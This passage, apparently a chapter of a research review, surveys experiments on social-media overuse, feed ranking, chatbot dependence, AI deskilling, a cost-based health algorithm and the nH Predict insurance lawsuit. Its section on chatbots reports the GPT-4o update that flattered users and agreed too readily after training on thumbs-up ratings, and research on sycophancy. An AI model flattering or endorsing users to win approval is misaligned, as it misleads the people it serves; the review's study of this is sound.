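A platform can fail a user by keeping her too long as well as by choosing the wrong posts. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, she wishes she had not spent the second phase of her visit on the platform. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) estimated how much of real people's use is like this. They define a self-control problem as using more today than you would have chosen for yourself in advance.

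This definition let them rely on choices as well as opinions. A limit that someone sets on Monday for Tuesday's scrolling is as much a choice as the scrolling itself.

The 2020 experiment included about 2,000 American adults, whose Android phones recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. One randomly chosen group could set daily limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and in most cases users could not override them immediately. Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average to have the limits for three weeks.

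To measure habit, the researchers separately offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Using an app less evidently makes it easier to keep using it less.

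Allcott and colleagues then put the two results into an economic model. Judging by the effect of the limits, self-control problems directly add about 22 minutes of use a day. Extra use today also makes people want to use more tomorrow, and with that effect accumulating over time, the model's total rises to 48 minutes a day, or 31% of all use. The larger figure is less secure because it also depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to price.

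The 31% is an average over very different people. A later brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones.

The 31% is an estimate of how much use self-control problems cause, not how much engagement optimisation causes. The experiment did not vary how any app ranked its content, and the apps included web browsers, which don't rank content. People can also stay up too late reading a newest-first feed. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them to set limits that matched their own ideal, which probably made the limits more effective. The estimated effect of self-control problems rose when the researchers reweighted their sample to look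 more like the American population.

Short-video feeds have since spread across the big platforms. Allcott and colleagues say this may have changed both the kind and the amount of addictive use, but they don't know by how much. TikTok was not among the apps they studied.

### Newer experiments on feeds

Several research groups have since changed what people see over weeks or months, instead of asking them about a single set of posts. Most of these studies measured political outcomes.

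Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. Earlier experiments that turned off the algorithm on Meta's platforms found no political effects, so the result may be particular to X. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* covers an experiment in *Science* in which researchers re-ordered the feeds of 1,256 American users of X without the platform's help. They found that ranking directly affects hostility between political camps.

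Two other studies looked at whether less harmful feeds put users off. One took place on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Researchers gave each of 2,000 American users one of three feeds for eight weeks (Northwestern University, 2026). One feed imitated the engagement ranking of the big platforms, one was chronological, and one was deliberately more diverse. People given the diverse feed saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before.

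*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people. A browser extension changed what participants saw on three platforms at once for six months around the 2024 American election. On average, the alternatives reduced dislike of political opponents, without sacrificing engagement according to the paper's title.

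If those last two results hold up, engagement and other goods conflict less sharply than one might fear. That fits Besbes and colleagues' model, in which the policy that maximises clicks gets only slightly more of them than one that serves users well. The results would also mean that feeds could have been better for years at little cost to the companies. However, we learn little about rest or concentration from either experiment. Both also tested feeds that researchers had designed, so they don't show what would happen if a company spent several years optimising the new rankings.

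### Chatbots and the thumbs-up

Chatbot developers use people's ratings of answers as their version of engagement. In the usual training method, people say which of two answers to the same question they prefer, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Developers can also use ratings from ordinary users.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time, days after releasing it. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained that month that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In May it added that it had introduced a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. The small number of users who tried the update in a live test before the release had seemed to like it.

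A thumbs-up is an explicit judgement, and so in one sense a stated preference, but it still misled OpenAI. This suggests that asking people is not enough by itself, and that it matters when they answer. Someone who has just heard that her business plan is brilliant would be better able to rate that advice six months later.

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue for optimising language models for well-being, and time horizon is central to their case. They define sycophancy as unjustified agreement or endorsement, and argue that it is a predictable result of rewarding whichever answer people like best at the end of a turn. The outcomes that matter, such as less regret or a better relationship, may take weeks to appear. By then it is hard to tell which of several hundred answers contributed to them, so developers train on what they can measure immediately.

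They cite three findings in support. Language models endorse questionable ways of seeing a situation much more often than people do. Users readily take personal advice from chatbots, but their well-being does not improve. Sycophantic models make users more dependent on them and less inclined to act for the good of others. They also cite press reports of people whose delusions grew over weeks of conversation with agreeable chatbots. Those cases are alarming but can't show how common the problem is.

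The problem is much the same for chatbots as for feeds, but worse in one respect. Training has far more room to produce whatever wins approval, because a chatbot composes each answer from scratch, while a feed can only choose among posts that somebody has already written.

Not all users want to be challenged, though. Anderson and colleagues note that people complained again when ChatGPT later became colder. This is one reason the researchers ask only for an optional mode, in which the user chooses whether the assistant simply carries out requests, thinks a problem through with her or pushes back. The complaints are also a reason not to assume that a less pleasant answer is wiser.

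### In defence of engagement

Engagement does carry real information about what people value. On Allcott and colleagues' estimate, 69% of use would remain if nobody had a self-control problem. They put the loss from overuse at $20.3 billion a year across all American social media users, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. These are rough figures, but the gap is wide enough to make it very unlikely that most people would be better off if the platforms vanished. (Experiments that pay people to leave a platform test this more directly.)

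Engagement data may also be more useful than they appear when combined in a weighted sum. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treat value as a hidden cause of various kinds of behaviour and infer it from the whole pattern. They applied the method to millions of Twitter users but checked the results only qualitatively, so how much better it serves users is an open question.

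How far engagement departs from value depends on the content. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising value if nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it is about equally worthwhile. These conditions may roughly hold for a recipe site, but Milli and colleagues' findings on political tweets suggest that they didn't hold for Twitter in 2023.

A second defence of engagement is that surveys would be worse. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than behaviour does, so nobody can train a personalised feed for hundreds of millions of people on survey answers alone. People also tire of questions, and their answers have biases of their own, as the missing political opponents showed. This is a strong argument against replacing engagement with surveys, but not against using surveys to check it. A study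 of only 806 people was enough to find that Twitter's ranking did badly on political tweets. A company could run a similar study every month, and rely less on engagement wherever changes that raised it lowered satisfaction.

The remaining argument is that a firm that annoys its users will lose them. The GPT-4o episode supports this, since OpenAI reversed course within days, but flattery is easy to notice and users could post screenshots of it. Milli and colleagues had a similar expectation about Twitter. Because platforms test their rankings for how well they keep users, and people would rather return to something that makes them feel good, they expected the engagement feed to leave readers happier and less angry. The feed did make readers happier, but it also made them angrier.

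In the four-attribute feed, the threat of leaving prevented only the larger losses, and the same seems to be true here. Participants in Allcott and colleagues' control group predicted their future use fairly well, underestimating it by only about 4%. Yet the average participant spent about 155 minutes a day on the six apps, compared with the 107 or so that the model implies they would have spent without self-control problems.

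## What experiments show about attention, rest and independence

Forty-eight minutes a day of unwanted use is a serious loss if it replaces sleep or time with friends, but a small one if it replaces television. Researchers have studied what people give up by taking products away from them, or asking them to use one every day, and recording what changed. There are large randomised trials on how people spend the time they get back and one good trial on attention, but most of the evidence on independence is observational.

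### Two weeks without mobile internet

In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) asked 467 iPhone owners in the United States and Canada to install an app that cut their phones off from the internet for two weeks. Calls and texts still worked, and participants could go online on a laptop. A randomly chosen 242 started at once, and the other 225 served as the comparison group for two weeks before starting.

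Everyone took a five-minute test of sustained attention three times. Pictures of cities and mountains appear on a screen, and the participant presses a key for each city but not for the mountains, which make up a tenth of the pictures. The score is

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is the share of cities she presses for, *F* is the share of mountains she wrongly presses for, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who presses for 98% of cities and 25% of mountains scores about 2.7. If she cuts her mistakes on mountains to 20%, she scores about 2.9.

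| | Start | After 2 weeks | After 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blocked in weeks 1–2** | | | |
| Phone use, minutes a day | 314 | 161 | 265 |
| Attention score | 2.75 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| **Blocked in weeks 3–4** | | | |
| Phone use, minutes a day | 336 | 322 | 190 |
| Attention score | 2.85 | 2.81 | 3.00 |

Each group improved during its two weeks offline. The waiting group took the test twice before going offline and didn't improve, so practice doesn't explain the first group's gain. Relative to the waiting group, that gain was 0.20 points, or roughly a quarter of an SD, judging by the paper's standard errors. Castelo and colleagues compare the improvement to ten years of age-related decline on the same test. Their effect sizes (0.23 for attention and 0.56 for mental health) divide the average change by how much people's changes varied, so they can't be compared with the SDs elsewhere in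 these sections.

Most participants did not keep to the plan. Only 266 set up the block, and 119, about a quarter of all participants, kept it on for at least ten of the fourteen days. The main analysis rightly includes people who failed to comply, because excluding them would mean comparing the strong-willed with everyone else. But it leaves out anyone who missed a test, so the attention result rests on 244 people, just over half of those who signed up. Those who finished the study started with better attention and mental health than those who dropped out, and 83% of the sample were keen to use their phones less.

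Participants' expectations may also have affected the results, because they knew the study was about phones and well-being. A high score on an attention test is harder to fake than a good mood on a questionnaire, but someone who has just given up the internet for a fortnight may try harder on the test. Castelo and colleagues suggest comparing the block with another activity that people expect to help them. Neither such a trial nor an independent replication seems to have appeared.

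One of the paper's headline figures is that about 91% of participants improved on at least one of three outcomes (attention, mental health and well-being). If the block had done nothing, and each score were equally likely to rise or fall independently of the others, 87.5% would still have improved on at least one. The chance figure is somewhat lower in practice because mood and mental health tend to move together. The group averages are much better evidence of the block's effect.

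It is also unclear why attention improved. People reported more sleep, self-control and time offline, and these changes statistically accounted for part of the gain in mood but none of the gain in attention.

### Has attention declined in general?

A gain from blocking the internet doesn't prove that the internet had damaged anyone's ability to concentrate, because the block may simply have removed a distraction. The review *Digital Media and Attention* covers 110 experimental studies with 12,054 participants. Most of the studies measured immediate distraction, such as from multitasking or having a phone on the desk, and relatively few looked for lasting changes.

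Even some of the immediate effects are in doubt. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* notes that some researchers have confirmed that the mere presence of a phone harms performance, while others have found nothing or mixed results. *Media-multitasking and attentional control* describes the results of studies comparing heavy and light media multitaskers as inconsistent and inconclusive.

Past test results provide a more direct check on the idea that people can no longer concentrate. *Is there a Flynn effect for attention?* (Andrzejewski, Zeilinger and Pietschnig, 2024) pooled 287 samples, with over 21,000 people from 32 countries, who took the same test between 1990 and 2021. Test-takers cross out every letter d with two dashes among many similar symbols. Adults' concentration scores rose moderately over the period. Children became faster but made more mistakes, and their overall concentration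 stayed about the same.

Yet people do seem to switch tasks more often. In her book *Attention Span* (2023), the psychologist Gloria Mark reports that computer users stayed on one screen for an average of two and a half minutes in 2004, and about 47 seconds in more recent studies. People may concentrate as well as ever when an examiner asks them to, but have less control over their attention when alone with a computer. Mark's figures are observational, so they can't separate the effects of recommender systems from those of work email and group chats.

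### Where the time goes when an app disappears

If feeds compete with rest, people who give up a feed should rest more. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users $102 each to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The main comparison covers about 1,600 people, and over 90% of the paid group complied.

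This freed about an hour a day. People spent less time online overall, and said they watched more television alone and saw more of their friends and family. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 SD, and they still used Facebook less after the payments stopped.

Little of this is evidence about unstructured rest, since watching television isn't rest in that sense. Allcott and colleagues also asked in their survey about time spent alone without a screen, but their examples were cooking, reading and exercising, so they would have counted an hour sitting on the stoop in the same category as an hour at the gym.

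*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, which used phone logs instead of memory. The researchers paid 27% of participants $150 to stay off one of the two platforms for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and paid the rest $25 to stay off it for only the first of those weeks. The trial therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks off the platform.

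| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Missed the final survey | 10% | 13% |
| Change in use of that app, minutes a day | −37 | −20 |
| Change in use of all phone apps, minutes a day | −9 | About 0 |
| Change in emotional state | +0.060 SD | +0.041 SD |

About three quarters of the time people saved on Facebook, and all of the time they saved on Instagram, went to other apps on the same phone. The remaining nine minutes saved on Facebook may not have been rest either, because the logs did not cover televisions. In the 2018 study, people's own reports suggested a bigger shift towards life offline. The logs are better evidence, but they come only from the roughly one quarter of participants who agreed to tracking and supplied enough data.

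This is the best available measurement of business stealing between apps. In the invented 16-hour example with two rival systems, 71% of each extra minute one system gained came from the other. The real figures are about as high, or higher, though it is a coincidence that the Facebook figure is so close. In both cases, when someone spends less of the evening on one app, most of the freed time goes to other apps.

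Leaving Facebook or Instagram slightly improved people's emotional state, measured by how often they said they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. Psychological treatments and exercises improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average. Leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect, and leaving Instagram about 15%. The Instagram result is no longer statistically significant after Allcott and colleagues adjust for the 61 outcomes they tested. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved more, by 0.111 SD, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

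The participants were also unusual. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and it excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave, so the people most attached to the platforms were missing. Between 15% and 20% of the paid group still used the platform on a typical day, and the estimates adjust for this. Instagram had launched Reels, its short-video feed, only that August, so leaving Instagram today may have different effects.

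### Sleep and time-use diaries

Two randomised trials found that people slept better, both based on participants' own reports. Castelo and colleagues' participants said they slept slightly longer while their phones were offline. He, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of restricting bedtime mobile phone use*, asked 19 people to put their phones away for the half hour before bed and another 19 to carry on as usual. After four weeks, those who put their phones away fell asleep about 12 minutes sooner and slept about 18 minutes longer. With so few participants, the true effects could be much smaller or larger.

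National time diaries show no sign that phones are taking large amounts of sleep from the whole population. In the American Time Use Survey, average sleep rose from about 8.6 hours a day in 2003 to 8.8 in 2019 and about 9.0 in 2024. Leisure has stayed at around five hours a day. About half of that is television, while relaxing and thinking take up roughly a quarter of an hour.

The survey's sleep category includes time spent lying awake. Its population is also ageing, which raises average sleep and leisure because retired people have more time. Interviewers record only the main activity, so someone who scrolls through her phone during a film is counted as watching television, and an hour of rest that a phone interrupts ten times looks the same as an uninterrupted hour. The diaries are therefore good evidence against a collapse in the amount of rest, but they provide little information about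 its quality.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

Independence is harder to study by taking a tool away, because people who already rely on it may do badly for a while even if it has done them no lasting harm. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, instead asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The final sample was 981 people.

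Each participant was randomly assigned to one of nine versions of the task, which combined three reply formats with three kinds of topic. The chatbot replied in text, in a neutral voice or in a more expressive, "engaging" voice, and participants talked about personal subjects, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. To measure emotional dependence, Fang and colleagues asked participants how much they felt they needed the chatbot and how distressed they were without it.

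Participants who used a chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less with other people, even after allowing for their answers at the start. This is the most quoted result, but it is a correlation, because nobody assigned people to heavy or light use. Someone having a bad month may well talk to a chatbot more.

The results from the randomised part of the study were less alarming. For a given amount of use, people with the engaging voice were slightly less dependent than people who typed, by about a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. But the engaging voice also kept people talking longer, for 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, so the groups are no longer strictly comparable once the researchers adjust for time.

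Participants on average became a little less lonely during the month, and also socialised less. Neither change can be attributed to the chatbot, because every group used one. Fang and colleagues note that the holidays or the season might explain both. Participants also spent little time with the chatbot. The text group averaged less than the five minutes requested, whereas a person with an AI companion might talk to it for hours.

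### Handing over decisions

Users may also let a chatbot make decisions for them, which is a different problem from needing it for comfort. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers worked. An AI classifier flagged conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, some users asked Claude what to say to a partner and then sent its wording unchanged.

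The classifier found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, of distorted value judgements in one in 2,100 and of distorted actions in one in 6,000. Milder cases appeared in around one in 50 to one in 70. On average, users rated the risky conversations higher than others, which fits OpenAI's experience with the thumbs-up. The ratings fell below average when there were signs that the user had acted on the advice and regretted it.

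This is an observational study of transcripts, which contain little about users' lives. A woman who sends Claude's message word for word may have spent an hour checking that it expressed what she meant. She may also have asked her sister to write such messages before chatbots existed. The rates measure how often something might be going wrong, not how often people became less able to run their own lives.

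### Skills that fade and skills that grow

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken a skill comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland for *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). The centres had introduced software that highlights possible growths on screen during bowel examinations. The doctors used it for only some patients.

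In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the software. If a loss of skill caused this fall of six percentage points, it would matter a great deal to patients.

The study was observational, though, and the total number of examinations rose by almost three quarters, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which is below their earlier rate without it. Either they had become so much worse that the software could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, which would explain some of the fall without any loss of skill.

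In their position paper *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. They argue that this creates a trap, because people need the same expertise to check the AI's output. They also describe how AI can reduce people's dependence on others by helping them with tasks they would otherwise have handed to someone else or left undone. For instance, a blind person who previously had to call a sighted volunteer to read a food label can now use the app Be My Eyes to have AI describe a photo of it.

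People also sometimes keep what they learned from a tool after it is gone. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their company gave them an assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, workers solved 15% more problems per hour on average, and less experienced workers solved about 30% more. When the software broke down, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before it arrived. The company did not choose at random who got the assistant first, so this study is also observational.

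The results may differ because of how much people had left to learn. A new support worker learns from the good answers she sees all day, while an experienced doctor already knows what an adenoma looks like and has more skill to lose if she stops searching for it. None of these studies was designed to test this explanation. They also measure performance at work, where an employer has a reason to notice a decline, whereas nobody keeps a similar record of whether Margaret can still plan a week's meals.

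### Users who would prefer a platform not to exist

Experiments that pay one person to leave a platform don't measure what happens when everyone leaves. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) had American university students make choices about both cases, with a real chance that the researchers would carry those choices out.

Active TikTok users wanted an average of $59 to give it up for four weeks if their fellow students stayed on it, which is the usual way to measure what TikTok is worth to them. But the same users were willing to *pay* an average of $28 for everybody at their university, including themselves, to be off it. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. By the second measure, 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users would be better off if the platform did not exist.

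These answers are consistent if being left out makes students worse off. On average, a student is $59 worse off if she alone leaves TikTok than if she stays, and $28 better off if everyone leaves. Being the only one without TikTok must therefore be $87 worse than nobody having it. Most of the value that students appeared to get from TikTok is the value of not being left out.

A student in a collective trap may have no trouble with self-control. She uses TikTok as much as she means to, given that her friends are on it. A time limit would only cut her off from them, so she needs other people to leave too. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured a different problem in *Digital Addiction*, overuse that people could reduce by setting limits on their own phones.

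The result also weakens part of the case for engagement. Estimates that a platform is worth tens or hundreds of billions of dollars to its users come largely from asking people how much they would need to be paid to leave, usually while everyone else stays. Those sums include compensation for being left out, a harm the platform creates. It is uncertain how far this applies beyond universities, because students live unusually close to the people they follow. The study also concerns many users of one platform, which is a different problem from many systems acting on one user.

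### Removing a product is not changing its target

Someone who deactivates Facebook loses the engagement ranking, but also her friends' news and the local buy-and-sell group. If the ranking harms her and the rest helps her, the two effects could largely cancel out, and a deactivation trial would find almost nothing. A small effect like 0.060 SD therefore doesn't prove that the choice of target hardly matters. It also doesn't prove that a better target would help, because the harm could come from having a feed at all. To separate these possibilities, researchers have to keep the product and change how it works, as they did on X and Bluesky, but measure concentration and rest.

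The closest experimental evidence on independence comes from a trial in a Turkish secondary school. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned classes, with nearly a thousand pupils between them, to practise mathematics with a standard chatbot, an AI tutor or neither. Both tools used GPT-4, but teachers had helped design the tutor to give hints rather than answers. Scores during practice rose by 48% with the standard chatbot and by 127% with the tutor. Compared with pupils who had practised without AI, those who had used the standard chatbot scored 17% worse in an exam without either tool, and those who had used the tutor scored about the same.

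A trial that only compared AI with no AI would have missed this, and practice scores alone would have made both tools look beneficial. The trial covered four sessions in one subject, so it can't show the effects of years of use. But it is strong evidence that the same model can weaken or preserve what people can do alone, depending on how its designers instruct it.

People who want to use something less may do better to cut down than to give it up completely. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial in which some people avoided their smartphones for seven days and others used them for an hour less each day. Both groups became less anxious and more satisfied with life than people who changed nothing. Four months later, the improvements were stronger and more stable in the group that had only cut down. Participants reported their own phone use, which people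 tend to estimate inaccurately.

Each of these studies concerns one product, except for the trials that restricted whole phones. Without Facebook, people used their phones for only nine minutes less a day. Without mobile internet, they used them for about two and a half hours less, and said they spent more time outdoors, exercising and seeing people, and less time watching and reading media on any device. This difference suggests that when people give up a single app, rival products may take over the time they spent on it.

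It could also be because Castelo and colleagues' participants were keener to change, or because the block removed much more than feeds, including maps and online music. To find out, someone would have to recruit one group of people, block a single app for some and every feed for others, and leave the rest of the phone working.

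## What health, insurance and retail systems optimise, and what falls outside

Researchers can't pay someone to give up her health insurer for four weeks, so they learn about Margaret's other systems from company records, court filings, new laws and a few trials. One advantage of the records over research on feeds is that they often show what a company built its software to predict.

### An algorithm that took cost for illness

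American hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm, drawing on its data, its target and the patients' medical records. Press reports later identified it as Impact Pro, a product of Optum, which is owned by UnitedHealth Group.

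At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% entered the programme automatically. For other patients in the top 45%, their own doctors decided whether to enrol them. The score predicted a patient's total medical costs over a year. Cost is a convenient proxy for need because insurers already hold the figures and sicker people usually cost more.

But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. The algorithm therefore ranked Black patients as healthier than they were, even though it predicted costs accurately for both groups. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

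The researchers then trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each one placed in the top 3%.

| Target | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
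| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected and captured about 40% more illness, but it missed some expensive patients.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million people and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. With a target that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to see the change in a later version of the product, but their paper does not report a release or any effect on patients' health.

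Doctors had hardly corrected the error. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, and random selection among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%. Software might catch such errors better. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method called AEquity, which identified the biased target using data from 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data.

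This was the same kind of proxy fault as the Hanoi rat tails. The hospital wanted to help the sickest patients, and its records showed who they were, so the fix was to replace one column of data with another.

### Monitoring older people at home

Local authorities and health services supply older people with *telecare*, such as fall detectors, door sensors and pill dispensers that alert a call centre. They mostly judge it by whether it keeps people out of hospitals and care homes.

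The results so far are disappointing. In England's Whole System Demonstrator trial, Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues (2013) followed 2,600 people with social care needs for a year. Of those with telecare, 46.8% went into hospital, compared with 49.2% of those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Telecare did not clearly reduce moves into care homes either. Howard, Gathercole and colleagues (2021) gave people with dementia either a full package of devices or only basic alarms. Over two years, the full package did not significantly lengthen the time they lived at home. Those who had it also rated their quality of life somewhat lower, though their carers reported no such difference.

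Telecare may still help some people a great deal, such as a man whose pill reminder keeps him out of a care home. On average, though, the trials give little support to the claim that monitoring increases independence. There is even less evidence that it reduces independence. In *Ageing with Telecare*, Mort, Roberts and Callén (2013) draw on fieldwork in Europe to argue that monitoring can become coercive if care services won't accept that some people don't use the devices, or use them in unplanned ways. That is a reasonable warning, but fieldwork can't show how often this happens.

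Neither trial's main outcome measured how much say people had over their own days. Most of the equipment also followed fixed rules, whereas newer products learn a resident's routine from sensors and flag departures from it. This could reduce false alarms, or it could lead to a phone call every time the resident sleeps late.

### Predicting how long a patient will stay

Over half of Americans eligible for Medicare, the public health insurance for people over 65, now use a private version called Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer gains when it spends less on care. Nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay are among the more expensive kinds of care.

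naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, manages this care for several insurers with the help of a tool called nH Predict. The tool compares a patient with a database of earlier ones and estimates, among other things, how long she will stay in a nursing facility and how much function she will regain.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of what happens next, which the plaintiffs in the lawsuit dispute. The company says about 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and similar professionals) use the estimates to plan patients' discharge and to help choose when to review whether they still need to stay. Coordinators can approve more days but can't refuse them. They pass doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors, who apply Medicare's rules without relying on nH Predict. The company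 adds that in May 2023 coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorisation, the insurer's approval before a patient enters a facility.

The plaintiffs allege that the tool in effect replaced the doctors. The first plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The newsletter also describes internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 goal of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, with staff who missed it at risk of discipline.

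Both accounts could be partly right. A doctor may sign every refusal, but if coordinators are held accountable for the gap between actual and predicted days, the prediction has become their target. It would be a poor target because it is based on how long similar patients stayed, which may be less time than they needed. Earlier insurers also cut stays short, and some families ran out of money. Cost was a misleading guide to illness for much the same reason.

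#### What the records show

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. In 2020, UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay. The rate rose to 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for nursing facilities was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. A company presentation from January 2022 describes a coordinator completing nH Predict while the patient is still in hospital, to choose the best place for the patient to go next.

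UnitedHealthcare was automating its reviews during these years, but that doesn't prove software caused the refusals. When the company tested a different automated model in 2021, refusals rose because of evidence that the original reviewers had missed, according to the minutes of an internal meeting. The Senate staff call the figures troubling whether software or people made the decisions.

They found the clearest evidence of a target at CVS, a rival. The company tested a model built to approve as many hospital admissions as possible and concluded that it threatened profits, because it approved too many cases that CVS thought should be refused. In 2021 CVS also began using AI to cut spending on nursing facilities. It first expected to save about $4 million a year, but within seven months it projected that an expanded version would save more than $77 million over three years.

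#### The 90% error rate

People often quote an error rate of 90% for nH Predict. HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that the figure comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that patients won about 90% of appeals but only 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Patients who appeal probably have the strongest cases, so we can't infer from these appeals whether few or nearly all of the other 9,980 refusals were mistaken.

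Better figures for the industry as a whole come from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), in which the inspector general of the US health department examined requests for admission to nursing facilities in June 2024. According to a summary by PALTmed, an association of clinicians, *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95 appealed SNF admission denials* (2026), 19 insurers refused 12% of requests. Patients and providers appealed against 18% of the refusals and won 95% of those appeals. For every 1,000 requests, there were therefore 120 refusals, about 22 appeals and about 21 reversals. Insurers later judged about one in six of their refusals to be wrong, and most of the rest were never appealed.

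The trade site DistilINFO reports that naviHealth handled about half of these requests and refused 14% of them, and that 97% of the refusals that were appealed were overturned. The requests were for prior authorisation, and UnitedHealth says coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for those a year earlier. If that is true, the figures show that insurers refuse too much care even without the tool, although HEALTH CARE un-covered treats the 97% as evidence about the algorithm.

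#### Where the case stands

A federal judge dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims in February 2025 but let two contract claims go ahead. Those two claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and how much money UnitedHealth expected to save by buying naviHealth. The company does not have to disclose the source code.

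No court has decided whether the tool made coverage decisions. Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class action and expects the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027.

*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) proposes, as one measure of damages, the amount that members overpaid for their insurance. That amount is far easier to calculate across a large class than each member's own losses, such as the chance to walk up her own stairs again.

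### Paying people to walk and drive carefully

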